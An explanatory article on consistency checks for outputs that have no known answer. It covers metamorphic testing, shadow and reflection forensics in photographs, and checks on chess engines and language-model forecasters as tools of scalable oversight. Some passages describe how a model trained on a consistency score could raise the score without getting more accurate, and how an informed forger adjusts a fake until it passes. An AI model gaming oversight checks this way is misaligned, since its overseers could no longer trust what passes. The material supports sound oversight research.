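# Consistency checks for AI outputs that humans cannot verify, from photo forensics to language models

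## Checking an answer without knowing the right one

A consistency check tests whether several outputs of an AI model, or several parts of one output, satisfy a relation that the correct answers must satisfy. Overseers use such checks when they lack ground truth, which here means the correct answer established independently of the model, and so cannot compare the model's answers with an answer key as in an ordinary evaluation. They compare the answers with one another, or with facts they already have, and look for combinations that cannot all be right.

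The right answer can be unavailable for different reasons. Chess engines play far better than any person, so nobody can reliably judge an engine's rating of a position in the middle of a game, although anyone can see who won at the end. Nobody can know whether a forecast for 2040 is correct until then. When a photograph shows an event that no one else witnessed, the scene is gone and only the picture is left. In law, people disagree about what the right decision is, and sometimes the decision itself removes the evidence needed to check it. Once a court jails a suspect for fear of reoffending, no one can find out whether the suspect would have reoffended.

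### The general rule

The method takes its general form from Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. Let f be the model and f(x) its output for an input x. A correct answer exists for each input, but the overseer does not know it. What the overseer does know is a pair of relations, P on inputs and Q on answers, such that whenever P holds of some inputs, Q must hold of their correct answers. The model is consistent with respect to P and Q if, for all inputs,

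P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

The relation Q is the constraint, and a set of outputs that breaks Q while P holds is a violation. In a violation, at least one output must be wrong, because the correct answers satisfy Q and the model's outputs do not. This argument does not use the value of any correct answer.

An election can illustrate a small example from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026). A model forecasts the chance that a candidate wins by at least 1% and, separately, the chance that she wins by at least 5%. Anyone who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%, so the first chance must be at least as large as the second. If the model answers 40% to the first question and 55% to the second, it has made a mistake, and a person who knows nothing about the candidate can see it.

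No election result can prove a single 40% forecast wrong, but two forecasts can be inconsistent whatever the result. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 55% chance of winning by at least 5%. If she wins by 5% or more, both events happen. If she wins by at least 1% but less than 5%, only the first happens. Otherwise, neither does. However the forecaster divides 100% among these three cases, the first event must be at least as likely as the second, so the forecasts of 40% and 55% can't both be right. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) defines a consistency constraint as one that must hold however the questions resolve, and for any forecast by a model of the world that gets the remaining uncertainty right.

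### What violations and passes are worth

Even after finding the violation, the overseer can't tell from the two numbers alone whether to correct the first forecast, the second, or both. If the true chances are 60% and 55%, only the first forecast was off, and if they are 40% and 25%, only the second was. If they are 10% and 5%, both were off.

We learn less when answers pass a consistency check than when they fail one. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) illustrates this with two experts who take the same test. If they disagree on any question, they cannot both have full marks, but if they agree on every question, they could have any score from zero to full marks.

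The same paper uses a toy example to show how much logic alone can exclude. A classifier sorts ten items into two classes, putting four in class A and six in class B. Before those totals are known, there are 286 possible results, each a combination of how many items truly belong to A, how many of those the classifier got right, and how many of the B items it got right. The totals rule out all but 35 of them without an answer key. However, the remaining 35 still include both the result in which the classifier got everything right and the one in which it got everything wrong.

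Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several consistency checks. The probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to one, and two phrasings of the same question get the same answer. But the forecaster fails a check on conditional probabilities, which requires the chance of A times the chance of B given A to equal the chance of both. Half times half is a quarter, and the forecaster has answered a half. Because each constraint excludes different errors, an overseer can rule out more wrong answers with several constraints than with one, but passing every check does not prove that an answer is correct.

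Whether an answer passes a consistency check can still be evidence of its accuracy. *Latent Coherence* (2026) reports that, within every model it tested, answers with large violations of a probability law had two to five times the error of coherent ones. This is a correlation, and someone has to measure it on questions with known answers before relying on it elsewhere.

### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers have faced this problem for decades, because many programs have no practical test oracle, which is a way to decide whether a program's output is correct. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a way to test such programs without one.

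One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. It is easy to check that the returned route exists, but in a large network it is hard to check that no shorter one does. If every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from x to y equals the shortest distance from y to x, so the tester can swap the endpoints, run the program again and compare. The tester can also pick a stop on the returned route and ask for the shortest routes from x to the stop and from the stop to y, whose lengths must add up to the total. The report includes a program with one faulty line, which overwrites a stored distance with a newer one even when the newer one is larger. On a sample network the program returns a route of length 34, which doesn't look wrong by itself, but the follow-up queries expose the fault.

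Testers usually set aside a test that finds no error. Chen and colleagues used such tests to create new ones, on the working assumption that the program still had bugs even though its output looked correct. They also noted the limits of program checkers, a related idea from the computer scientist Manuel Blum in which a second program checks the first one's output. Any output the checker rejects is wrong, but an output it accepts may be wrong too.

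Fluri and colleagues describe their framework as an instance of metamorphic testing, in which a relation between inputs implies a relation between outputs. In most earlier work on machine learning, the correct answers were hard to obtain, whereas Fluri and colleagues chose tasks where nobody has them. Terragni (2026) notes in *From Untestable to Testable* that an engineer writes a relation once and can then apply it to millions of generated inputs without a single labelled answer, which holds for these tasks too. Terragni lists Meta, NASA and Google among the organisations that have used the technique.

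### Sound checks and false negatives

A check is sound if correct answers never fail it, so that every violation is a real error. Everything said so far about violations assumed a sound check, but checks on ordinary language are often unsound.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, applied 36 relations to three language models in about 560,000 tests, and the models failed 18% of them on average. In one of the clear failures, GPT-4 answered that a premise left a hypothesis open, then answered that the hypothesis followed from the premise after the researchers paraphrased the input. But when the researchers checked 937 violations by hand, only around 60% were genuine errors, so a violation alone does not prove that the model made a mistake. In the rest, a paraphrase or misspelling had changed the meaning, or the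 model had given two different answers that were both acceptable.

A check can be unsound in two ways. P may not really hold of the inputs, as with a bad paraphrase, or P may hold without Q strictly following. For example, in one of their chess checks, Fluri and colleagues require an engine's rating of a position to stay the same after the engine's own recommended move. Even a very good engine's rating may drift a little, because uncertainty falls as the game goes on, so they disregard differences that small. They mostly used constraints that always hold, and accepted that they would find fewer errors as a result.

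False negatives are wrong outputs that pass the check. Making a check sound usually produces more of them, because the easiest way to avoid rejecting correct answers is to loosen the constraint. *Exposing Photo Manipulation with Inconsistent Shadows* (Kee, O'Brien and Farid, 2013) describes a check that lets an analyst mark a range of possible directions for a shadow when the exact direction is unclear. No authentic scene failed the check in the researchers' simulations. In one doctored photograph, however, the check missed an apple that they had rotated without moving its shadow. The range marked for that shadow was wide enough to cover the change.

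### Internal and external checks

An internal check compares a model's outputs with each other, while an external check compares them with facts or laws known independently of the model. Forecasts of the men's 100-metre world record allow both. Because a record can only improve, the internal check is that the forecast for 2036 must not be slower than the forecast for 2032. The external check is that no forecast may be slower than the current record. Suppose a model forecasts 10.2 seconds for 2028, 10.1 for 2032 and 10.0 for 2036. These forecasts pass the internal check because the times keep falling, but they fail the external check badly because the record has been below ten seconds for decades.

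Internal checks rely on logic, arithmetic and the meaning of the questions, so they rule out only answers that could not be true under any circumstances. A model whose answers are consistent but false will pass. To catch it, the overseer needs information about the actual world.

Checking against external facts also has drawbacks, however. The overseer has to know the relevant fact, and if the overseer's belief is mistaken, the check will reject a correct answer that contradicts it. That risk grows at the edge of knowledge, where people most want help from a strong model. Internal checks avoid this risk, and they don't require waiting for an outcome. For example, *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures incoherence in forecasts of stock returns two, five and ten years ahead, before the outcomes exist.

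### The place of these checks in scalable oversight

In AI safety, the wider problem is called scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI on tasks where people cannot judge the answers directly. Definitions vary in emphasis. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote one from 2016 about making good use of limited human attention and another from 2022 about supervising systems that may outperform people at the task. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) falls between the two and refers to outputs that people can no longer verify efficiently.

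Consistency checks help with both versions of the problem. The overseer doesn't have to be able to do the task, and once somebody has written the rule, a machine can apply it. The second advantage may be more pressing. Bodkin and colleagues, who study AI-written research code, argue that the volume of output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before any of it is too hard for an expert to understand.

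Most proposals in the field aim to extract an answer that the overseer can trust. In debate, for example, two AI models each try to convince a judge of a different answer. Fluri and colleagues present their checks, which look for demonstrably wrong answers, as a complement to such methods. This aim is more modest but in one respect safer, because a violation of a sound check is an error whatever the model's abilities or motives, while the reliability of a debate depends on its judge. None of these methods is established practice, and Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight protocols in production.

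Consistency checks can also be misused. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a 2026 survey of AI systems that carry out science, observes that scalable oversight has to manufacture a signal of correctness where none is available, and that this signal can be "confidently wrong". A consistency score becomes such a signal when someone treats a high score as proof that the answer is correct.

### Why start from photographs

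Photo forensics, which tests whether a photograph is authentic, has worked under these conditions for years, and it is a promising template for checking AI outputs for three reasons. First, its constraints come from the physics of light and the geometry of the camera, so they do not depend on whoever made the picture. Second, they hold whatever the scene shows. Kee and colleagues used the same shadow check on two very different images, and found the shadows consistent in a photograph of the 1969 moon landing but inconsistent in a frame from an insurance commercial. Third, an analyst can apply the constraints without having seen the scene.

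The check also makes use of what people do well. They are bad at judging whether a shadow looks right, but fairly good at saying which object cast it. So the analyst marks which points on an object match which points on its shadow, and a computer does the geometry. A second analyst who doubts the result can dispute a particular mark. The check is sound only if the scene has one dominant light source and the lens has little distortion, but an analyst can state and examine these assumptions, which isn't possible with most judgments about a picture.

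Forensic analysts developed these methods to catch people using editing software. Hany Farid, one of the researchers behind the shadow check, explains in *Photo forensics from lighting shadows and reflections* that the methods worked well partly because forgers editing a flat image struggle to match the scene's three-dimensional geometry. AI image generators seemed to share that weakness, since they learn from large numbers of pictures and have no explicit model of the scene. Farid (2022) found geometric errors in images from OpenAI's DALL·E 2 in *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, but thought it might be only a matter of time before generators learned to get perspective fully right. Kee and colleagues had already conceded that a well-informed forger could run their test on a fake and adjust the shadows until it passed.

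Paleka and colleagues raise the same worry about forecasts. A model trained on a consistency score could learn to raise the score without forecasting any better. This would be a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once the measure itself is optimized. A generator might come to obey a constraint because it represents the world better or because its training rewarded obeying it. The overseer sees only that the output passed and can't tell which happened, so it is unclear how much a pass is worth once the generator has learned the rules.

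## Testing a photograph's shadows, reflections and perspective

A camera with little lens distortion records straight lines in a scene as straight lines in the picture. Forensic analysts use this fact to check parallel edges, shadows and reflections. For each check, the analyst draws several lines on the picture and sees whether they meet at one point, as they must if the scene is genuine. That point often lies far outside the frame, which may be why people rarely notice when a line misses it.

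### Parallel lines and vanishing points

If a camera with focal length f sits at the origin and looks along the Z axis, a point (X, Y, Z) in the scene appears in the picture at (fX/Z, fY/Z), as Farid sets out. Dividing by the depth Z makes distant things look small. For example, two rails might run straight away from the camera, one metre to its left and one metre to its right. With f = 1, they appear at horizontal positions −0.5 and 0.5 at a depth of 2 metres, −0.1 and 0.1 at 10 metres, and −0.01 and 0.01 at 100 metres. In the picture, the rails converge on a single point, called the vanishing point.

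The same calculation works for any direction. A line that starts at (X₀, Y₀, Z₀) and runs in the direction (a, b, c) passes through (X₀ + ta, Y₀ + tb, Z₀ + tc), which appears in the picture at

(f(X₀ + ta)/(Z₀ + tc), f(Y₀ + tb)/(Z₀ + tc))

As t grows, the starting point matters less, and the image approaches (fa/c, fb/c). This limit depends only on the line's direction, so lines that are parallel in the scene share a vanishing point wherever they start. The exception is lines with c = 0, which never recede from the camera and stay parallel in the picture.

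The top edges of a box standing square to a tiled floor must therefore share the tiles' vanishing points, even though they are higher than the floor. Turning the box gives these edges new vanishing points, but they must still lie on the straight line through the floor's vanishing points, because the top of the box remains parallel to the floor. For level ground, this line is the horizon. So an analyst can test a kitchen counter against the floor without knowing whether the two line up.

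Rooms and buildings usually have edges in three perpendicular directions, and American Scientist's *How to Detect Faked Photos* (2017) describes a further test that uses all three. Their vanishing points form a triangle whose altitudes cross at the principal point, where the camera's optical axis meets the sensor. With the principal point as the origin and f as the focal length, vanishing points v₁, v₂ and v₃ correspond to edges in the directions (v₁, f), (v₂, f) and (v₃, f). Perpendicular directions have a dot product of zero, so v₁·v₂ and v₁·v₃ both equal −f², and v₁·(v₂ − v₃) = 0. The line from the principal point to v₁ is therefore perpendicular to the opposite side of the triangle, and the same is true for v₂ and v₃. In an authentic picture the principal point should be near the centre. If it is far off, someone may have altered the picture, or may only have cropped it.

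### Shadows and the light that cast them

Light travels in straight lines, so a point on a shadow, the point on the object that casts it, and the light source lie on one line in the scene and therefore in the photograph. An analyst can draw a line in the photograph from each shadow point through the matching object point and extend it. If there is only one light, all of these lines must pass through its image.

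The test works whether the light is a desk lamp or the sun, and whatever the shadow falls on. If a shadow runs across a floor and up a wall, the lines from both parts still meet at the light. Some earlier tests needed flat ground and upright objects, but Kee and colleagues assume nothing about the shapes in the scene. The analyst learns only where the light appears in the picture, not how far away it is, because every position along the same line of sight appears at the same point in the picture.

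For example, suppose a picture has shadow points at (0,0), (4,0) and (10,0), and the matching object points are (1,2), (4,2) and (8.5,2). The line from (0,0) moves one unit right for every two units up, so it reaches (4,8). The line from (4,0) is vertical and also passes through (4,8). The line from (10,0) moves 1.5 units left for every two units up, so it reaches (4,8) too. One light at that position could have cast all three shadows.

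Now suppose a forger pastes in a different object on the right, whose matching point is at (9,2). The line from (10,0) through that point reaches height 8 at x = 6 and misses the light by 4/√5, or about 1.8 units. The only change in the picture is that one corner is half a unit too far to the right.

This kind of analysis showed that "Golden Eagle Snatches Kid", one of the most watched YouTube videos of 2012, was fake. In the video, an eagle appears to lift a small child off a park lawn. According to American Scientist, the lines for the eagle and the child were inconsistent with those for the rest of the scene. The video's makers had added a computer-generated eagle and child to real footage.

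Shadows can also be checked against what is known about the light, such as the time of day, and this can reveal errors even when the shadows agree with each other. In *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?*, Nightingale, Wade and colleagues (2019) describe two climbers who claimed to have reached the summit of Everest in May 2016. Their photographs were time-stamped 6.25 a.m., but the shadows suggested a time closer to noon. After an investigation, the Nepalese government concluded that the couple had faked the pictures.

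### Reflections

An object's reflection in a flat mirror appears as far behind the surface as the object is in front of it. A line from any point on the object to its mirror image crosses the mirror at a right angle, so all these lines are parallel in the scene. They therefore share a vanishing point in the picture, by the same argument as for rails and tiles. That point is at (fa/c, fb/c), where (a, b, c) is now the direction perpendicular to the mirror. The same rule applies to reflections in windows and polished tabletops.

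*Exposing Photo Manipulation With Inconsistent Reflections* (O'Brien and Farid, 2012) turned this into a forensic test. The analyst only has to match points on an object with points on its reflection. Resizing the picture, changing its colours or compressing it has little effect on the result, because the relative positions of things in the picture stay roughly the same.

The camera's own reflection also belongs at the shared point, because the line from the camera perpendicular to the mirror leads to the camera's mirror image. Nightingale and colleagues describe a doctored picture that circulated after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and presented an innocent man as one of the attackers. He had photographed himself with an iPad while squarely facing a mirror. The forgers replaced the iPad with a Qur'an, which left no camera at the point where its reflection had to appear.

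### Wedges and half-planes

It is often impossible to draw exact lines on real photographs. The tip of a cone matches the tip of its shadow, but nobody can say precisely which point on a ball matches a given point on the edge of the ball's shadow. According to American Scientist, even slight errors in the chosen points can lead to false conclusions. In forensic work, an analyst could mistake an authentic photograph for a fake.

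Errors in marking points matter most when the lines are nearly parallel. For example, a vertical line through (4,0) and a line from (0,0) through (0.1,2) meet at a height of 80. If the analyst marks the object point at (0.15,2) instead, the lines meet at a height of about 53, so an error of 0.05 units moves the estimated position of the light by almost 27 units.

Kee and colleagues handle this by letting the analyst mark a range. From a point in the shadow, the analyst draws two lines that comfortably enclose whatever part of the object could have cast it. The wedge between the lines extends indefinitely beyond the frame, and the light must lie somewhere inside it. Their frame from an insurance commercial shows a boy flying through the air near a house. A dormer window clearly cast the tip of one shadow on the roof, so the wedge for that tip is narrow. The wedge for a point in the garage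 roof's shadow is wider, because it is harder to say which part of the roof's edge cast that point.

Objects also have attached shadows, which are the dark sides facing away from the light. On a rounded surface, the bright and dark sides meet along the terminator, the contour where the surface is side-on to the light. An analyst can't match individual points across the terminator, but the light must be on its bright side. Each attached shadow therefore confines the light to a half-plane, the area on one side of a line across the picture. Any small bulge can provide this constraint, and in the commercial Kee and colleagues used a fold in a man's shirt.

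Both kinds of constraint are easy to write down. Let x be the unknown position of the light in the picture, p a point on the boundary line, and n a vector at right angles to that line, pointing towards the permitted side. A half-plane is the inequality

n·x − n·p ≥ 0

and a wedge is a pair of such inequalities, one for each of its edges.

If the analyst in the example is unsure about the object on the right, they might draw a wedge from (10,0) that spans everything from (8,2) to (9.5,2). A light at (x, y) is inside this wedge if x + y ≥ 10 and 4x + y ≤ 40. The light at (4,8) gives 12 and 24, so the picture passes, even though the object point is at (9,2) instead of the correct (8.5,2). The wedge includes both points, so the test cannot distinguish them. The apple that Kee and colleagues rotated without moving its shadow went undetected for the same reason.

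### Solving for the light

Once the analyst has marked a number of shadows, the question is whether any single position satisfies every inequality at once. Stacking the vectors n as the rows of a matrix N, and the numbers n·p in a column P, turns the whole set into Nx − P ≥ 0. Kee and colleagues then allow each inequality to fall short by some amount, called its slack, and ask for the position that needs the least slack in total:

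minimise s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ subject to Nx − P ≥ −s and s ≥ 0

This is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. At least one light position fits all the shadows if the minimum is zero, and none does if it is greater than zero.

The slack does not reliably show which shadow is false. Suppose each of the three exact lines from the example, with the false object point at (9,2), is a wedge of zero width. If the vectors n have length one, slack is the distance from a line. The smallest total slack is 1, at (5,10), where the lines from (0,0) and (10,0) cross. All of it falls on the shadow at (4,0), which is genuine. This happens because the program minimizes total slack, and here the total is smaller when the slack falls on a true shadow than when it falls on the false one.

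Kee and colleagues add a search for a small set of conflicting constraints, so that anyone who doubts the verdict has fewer to inspect. The computer starts with two constraints picked at random and adds more at random, one at a time, until no position satisfies them all. It repeats this from many random starts and keeps the smallest conflicting set it finds, though there may be others of the same size. In a composite photograph of an angel and a draped cloth, the search reduced the analysts' 31 constraints to three, which came from the shadows that the angel's wing cast on the cloth, the cloth cast on itself, and the angel's chin cast on her neck.

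Even a small set of conflicting shadows only narrows down which object the forger added. In the worked example, any two of the three lines cross somewhere, so the smallest conflicting set contains all three, and the analyst needs other evidence to identify the added object. Additional shadows in the picture often provide that evidence. In the commercial, the shadows of the parents and the house are consistent with a single position for the light, and the boy's shadow conflicts with that position.

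All this changes if the light is behind the camera. The depth Z of the light is then negative, and dividing by a negative number turns its position upside down and swaps left and right. A sun high up behind the photographer's left shoulder ends up at the lower right of the picture plane, which is where the photographer's own shadow points. The lines still pass through that position, but they reach it the other way round, running from the object through the shadow. Every wedge and half-plane has to turn by 180 degrees about its marked point, and in the algebra the signs change:

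−Nx + P ≥ −s

A single light is either in front of the camera or behind it for every object in the scene, so either all the constraints are reversed or none are. An analyst may not know which case applies, so Kee and colleagues solve both versions, and the photograph passes if either can be solved without slack.

In the case in between, the direction from the camera to the light is parallel to the sensor, so the light has no finite position in the picture and the shadow lines run parallel. A method that looks for the point where exact lines cross has trouble here. But wedges widen with distance, so they still overlap at finite positions and the program finds a solution as usual.

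### How many shadows the check needs

A single wedge or half-plane rules out few positions for the light. To measure how much additional constraints help, Kee and colleagues rendered a scene with cones, spheres, a cloth and other objects under 147 different lights. They picked constraints at random from the scene and measured how often a randomly placed second light satisfied them by chance. The median probability was 0.73 with one constraint, 0.25 with three, 0.10 with five, 0.05 with eight and 0.01 with twenty. Each additional constraint helps less, presumably because most positions that satisfy eight constraints are close to the true light.

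A forger who roughly matches the lighting is harder to catch. In a second simulation, the researchers made about a million composites in which one light illuminated some of the objects and another light the rest. With 10 constraints, the check caught 80% of the fakes only when the two lights were at least 100 degrees apart as seen in the picture. A difference of 35 degrees was enough with 20 constraints, and 10 degrees was enough with 50.

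Any part of a shadow can supply a constraint, and Kee and colleagues consider it fairly easy to find fifty in a typical photograph. The simulation probably underestimates a skilled analyst, because it chose constraints at random and about two thirds of them were half-planes, which exclude less than a narrow wedge does. In one of their test images, eight constraints picked by a person exposed a floating sphere whose lighting was off by only 3.6 degrees, while the moon-landing photograph passed the test with eleven constraints.

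The analyst has to consider the tolerance and the number of shadows together. In the worked example, if the analyst allows an error of 0.2 units on either side of each object point, (1,2), (4,2) and (9,2), the three wedges overlap around (4.5,10) and the false object goes undetected. Three shadows are too few to catch an error of half a unit unless the analyst can mark them very precisely.

### Wrong shadows that pass

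Kee and colleagues also built a fake to defeat their own check. In a photograph of some toys, they moved each point of a robot's shadow along the ray from the light through that point's original position. The shadow is distorted, but the photograph still passes the check.

In the example, the object point is at (8.5,2) and its true shadow point is at (10,0). Moving the shadow point to (11.5,−2) puts it further along the line that runs through (8.5,2) to the light at (4,8), so the check misses this change. It can only detect a shadow point that has moved off that line.

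To catch a shadow that has slid along the ray, an analyst would have to know where the ray hits the ground, and therefore the shape and position of the surface. The method doesn't need that information, so it works on rubble and crumpled cloth as well as on flat floors, but it misses errors like the one in the robot example. The reflection test has the same limitation where it relies on lines meeting at a point, because a reflection can be too near the mirror or too far behind it and still lie on the correct line.

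The robot's shadow was contrived, and a forger who didn't know the method would be unlikely to produce it by accident. An informed forger can adjust the shadows until the fake passes, but this is harder when the existing constraints confine the light to a small closed region, because any new shadow must then point into that region. Kee and colleagues suggest combining the check with other ways of estimating the lighting (a later section covers combined checks). They expect this to make a convincing fake "more difficult, but never impossible".

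### What the analyst has to get right

Sunlight outdoors or a flash indoors usually provides the one dominant light that the shadow check needs. A scene with several lights is usually recognizable because each object casts several shadows. Under a large diffuse light, such as an overcast sky, there may be no clear shadows to check. Kee and colleagues think the approach could extend to larger light sources if the shadows are reasonably well defined.

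Lens distortion bends straight lines, so even in a genuine photograph the lines no longer meet at a single point. Analysts can estimate the distortion and remove it, or widen the wedges to allow for it, though they will then catch fewer fakes.

The analyst must also match the points correctly. The program Kee and colleagues used shades, at each new shadow point, the range of directions that earlier wedges leave open. If the object more than fills that range, a new wedge adds nothing, and if the object lies entirely outside it, the photograph is inconsistent. This saves time, but an analyst who can see which directions would make the photograph consistent may be tempted to draw the next wedge to fit them.

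Five people with some experience of photo editing, but none of this method, tried it after an hour of instruction. All five completed the analysis of a photograph into which the researchers had inserted a toy dinosaur, taking about half an hour on average. One had used an invalid constraint, but he agreed that it was wrong when the researchers asked him about it, and then finished the analysis correctly. The test was informal and used a single picture, but it suggests that non-specialists can do the check. Analysts have since applied the shadow and reflection checks by hand to 150 AI-generated images, according to Amped Software's *New Research on Shadows and Reflections Presented at WIFS 2024* (2025).

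### Why not just look?

Geometric tests are useful because people often can't see that a shadow is wrong. Farid and Bravo (2010), in *Image forensic analyses that elude the human visual system*, showed people simple computer-generated scenes and asked whether the shadows were consistent. People were right 95.5% of the time when the shadows came from lights on opposite sides of the scene, but otherwise only 52.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On reflections, they were right 55.7% of the time. Kee and colleagues later ran their method on several of the shadow images from this experiment, and it worked well.

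Nightingale and colleagues tried more realistic scenes and gave people more help. In one experiment, 102 people looked at computer-generated city streets. A marker showed them which lamppost's shadow might be wrong, and they could take as long as they wanted. They were right 61% of the time, only a little better than guessing. They also tended to accept scenes as consistent, recognising 75% of the consistent ones but catching only 46% of the inconsistent ones. In another experiment, people could rotate the shadow until it looked right, but only about half of the shadows ended up within 10 degrees of the correct direction.

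People's mistakes suggest that they compare what is visible in the frame with a rough idea of how it should look, and don't extend the lines in their heads to see where they meet. Whether they caught a false shadow depended weakly on how many degrees it had turned in the picture, but not on how far its line passed from the true light. With reflections, too, people did better when the error was larger. Once the researchers had pooled the three reflection experiments, they found no sign that a vanishing point close to the centre of the picture helped.

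More recent results in *Where Did the Light Come From?* (Morita, Kitada and colleagues, 2026) seem to contradict all this. The paper introduces ShadowBench, a set of 458 scenes from real photographs. In each scene, the researchers cut out an object together with its shadow, flipped the pair from left to right and put it back on the unchanged background. People picked the correct version 90.9% of the time when they saw both side by side, and judged a single picture correctly 92.6% of the time. These scores are rough because they come from three master's students, who each judged 80 scenes per task, but they are well above chance.

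The size of the error explains most of the difference. Flipping turned the shadow by 90 degrees or more in 85.4% of the scenes, and the median turn was 153 degrees, nearly the opposite direction. Errors this large make the test similar to Farid and Bravo's easy condition.

| Study | What people judged | Size of the error | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farid and Bravo | Shadows | Lights on the same side | 52.8% |
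| Farid and Bravo | Shadows | Lights on opposite sides | 95.5% |
| Nightingale and colleagues | Reflections | 1 degree on average | 50% |
| Nightingale and colleagues | Reflections | 2.4 degrees on average | 62% |
| Nightingale and colleagues | Reflections | 3.5 degrees on average | 73% |
| Morita and colleagues | Shadows, two versions side by side | 153 degrees (median) | 90.9% |

The degrees measure different things for reflections and shadows, and the scenes with the 1-degree error also had a more distant vanishing point. Within each kind of task, though, people notice large errors but miss the small ones that a competent forger makes.

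An overseer with many pictures to examine might prefer to ask an AI model. On the side-by-side task, where guessing gives 50%, GPT-5 scored 54.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 63.0%. The researchers tested both in June 2026, and newer models may do better. Both models could usually tell whether a visible shadow pointed left or right (GPT-5 was correct 88.1% of the time and Gemini 92.4%), but they could not relate that direction to the light in the rest of the scene. GPT-5 chose option B in 85% of the comparisons. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help the 19 open models on which the researchers tried it.

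A higher score would not be conclusive either, because a model can get the answer right for the wrong reason. Morita and colleagues also made fakes by rotating only the shadow, and the open models spotted 64.0% of them. But a rotated shadow no longer has a shape the object could cast, and it often shows traces of editing. When they kept only the pairs in which the shadow was still fully visible and the editing looked clean, the models' score fell to 57.1%, while people scored 94.4%.

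Training a model for the task raises the same problem. For *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026) rendered 500 scenes, each in one correct version and ten with a physical error, such as a missing reflection or a shadow in the wrong direction. They then trained vision-language models to find the errors. On a scale up to 100 that weights correct and faulty images equally, one model scored 94.8 on scenes it had not seen before. Its score fell to 86.7 when the objects, materials and lighting were also of new kinds. It fell further, to 77.9, when the scenes resembled those in training but the researchers had produced the same errors by another method, for instance by pasting in a shadow from a second rendering instead of moving the light. The model had evidently learned, in part, to recognize how the errors were made.

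The line from (10,0) through (9,2) misses the light by 1.8 units whether the forger pasted the object in, moved the lamp or generated the image with a prompt. Unlike someone relying on an impression or a trained model's score, an analyst who applies the geometry doesn't need examples of earlier fakes and can calculate in advance how large an error a given set of marks will expose.

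## Writing consistency rules for a model's answers

Photo forensics checks images against constraints from optics, such as vanishing points. An overseer can check a language model's answers for contradictions using constraints from logic, probability or the rules of a game. The overseer finds a relation that correct answers must satisfy, writes questions it should apply to, confirms that it does apply, asks the model each question separately, and compares the answers.

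The procedure closely follows metamorphic testing, as *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes it. Checking a model has one advantage over checking a photograph, which contains a limited number of shadows, because an overseer can always ask the model another question.

The model has to answer each question separately, because if it can see its earlier answers, it could make new ones agree with them without having a consistent view of the subject. For example, if it has just given a candidate a 40% chance of winning, it can subtract that from 100% to get a 60% chance of losing.

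### Chess positions with the same value

In chess, a program can confirm that the relation applies, so nobody has to judge it. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. Leela rates a position from −1, a certain loss for the player to move, to 1, a certain win. They used four rules:

- **Swapped sides.** If White takes over Black's set-up and Black takes over White's, the position is the same game with the colours exchanged, so its rating should not change.
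- **Rotated and reflected boards.** Turning the board or viewing it in a mirror changes nothing either, but only if there are no pawns and nobody can castle. Pawns move in one direction, and castling requires a king and rook on their original squares.
- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot affect the result. Leela rates each position for whoever moves next, so a rating of 0.3 before the move should become −0.3 after it.
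- **Recommended moves.** The same should hold, within a small tolerance, when the player makes the move that Leela considers best.

The researchers took 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. Pawnless positions are rare in such games, so for the second rule they generated 200,000 at random. They compared seven rotations and reflections of each and recorded the largest difference in rating.

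| Rule | Differ by more than 0.05 | Differ by more than 0.25 | Differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated and reflected boards | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 0.4% | 0.01% | less than 0.01% |

A difference of 0.5 is a quarter of the scale, and 0.09% of 200,000 positions is about 180. Leela was therefore consistent nearly all the time but occasionally very wrong. The first row may look worse than the others partly because it records the largest of several differences and covers positions unlike those in real games.

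In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate. A consistency check doesn't usually show which of two estimates is wrong, but here a person can tell by looking for the checkmate.

Leela became more consistent when it searched more deeply, but only slowly. With eight times as much search, the share of recommended moves that changed the rating by more than 0.05 fell from 19.5% to 6.5%. Engines of equal strength can also differ in consistency. The researchers tuned two versions of another engine, Stockfish, to play about as well as Leela. When they rotated or reflected the board, the rating changed by more than 0.5 in 1.8% of cases for the version that rates positions with a neural network, and in 0.4% for the version that uses a hand-written formula.

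All these positions were random or came from existing games. Deliberately searching for positions that cause the engine to fail finds more failures, as a later section describes.

### Forecasts that have to fit together

For forecasting, Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, OpenAI's current models in early 2023. They asked each question several times and took the median answer. Besides negation and paraphrase, they checked whether forecasts moved in only one direction for quantities that can only do so, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, and whether forecasts obeyed Bayes' rule. Under this rule, the chance of A times the chance of B given A equals the chance of B times the chance of A given B, since both products are the chance that A and B both happen.

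They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong. The scores have different formulas, so 0.2 means something different for each rule:

| Rule | Sets of questions | What counts as a strong violation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | The two chances add up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 | The highest and lowest of four answers differ by more than 0.2 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
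| Monotonicity | 50 | The rank correlation between five forecasts and their dates is below 0.6 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
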